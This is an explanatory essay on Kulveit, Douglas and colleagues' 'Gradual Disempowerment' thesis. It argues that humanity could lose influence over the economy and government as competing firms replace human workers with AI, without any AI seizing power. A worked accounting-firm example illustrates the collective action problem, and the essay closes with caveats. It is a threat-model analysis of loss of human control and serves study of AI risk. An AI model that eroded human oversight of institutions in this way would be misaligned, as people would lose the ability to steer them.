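In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. Workers earn about 60% of American national income, for example, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would depend less on workers, and governments that taxed AI profits would depend less on citizens' labour.

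Competition would encourage this. A firm that insists on close human oversight could lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster and more cheaply. Firms and workers would also have less reason to invest in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make people less useful and further replacement more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who yield to such pressures to replace those who resist.

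An example shows why looking at a larger total doesn't remove the pressure to hand tasks to AI. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms are each deciding whether to replace a trainee with an AI system. Each replacement saves that firm £2,000 a year but leaves fewer trained accountants to hire, which costs each of the 1,000 firms £5 a year.

An owner who replaces her trainee gains £2,000 and bears only £5 of the harm, so she is £1,995 better off than if she had kept him. But if all 1,000 firms do the same, each gains £2,000 and loses £5,000, which leaves it £3,000 worse off than if nobody had replaced anyone.

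Suppose the owner brackets broadly and considers the next ten years together. Replacing her trainee looks even better, because the advantage grows from £1,995 to £19,950. She might also work out how all 1,000 firms together are affecting the profession. If she then keeps her trainee while the others replace theirs, she loses £4,995 a year from their decisions and saves nothing. Although she understands the combined effect correctly, acting on it alone makes her worse off and reduces the harm to each of the other firms by only £5 a year.

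She might refuse anyway, out of principle. In a competitive market, though, her 999 rivals would have costs £2,000 lower than hers. A rule binding every firm would suit her much better, since each firm would be £3,000 a year better off than if all of them replaced their trainees. Seeing the combined harm could persuade her to support such a rule, even though it gives her no reason to hold back alone.

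Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough to make people coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them profit more. People might also notice late, because the economy could keep growing and many of them could become richer while their influence over it shrank. Someone in that position could add up everything she had handed over and find that she was better off by every measure she was shown.

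Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the future, and they don't measure how much influence anyone has lost so far. The argument depends heavily on whether AI can replace people in nearly all mental work, unlike earlier machines, which took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. If employers still need people for much of that work, workers will keep some bargaining power, and the combined harm may stay small. The accounting example also leaves out clients, who might pay less for their accounts. If each replacement saved clients more than £3,000 a year in total, the replacements would benefit society as a whole even though they harmed the firms.
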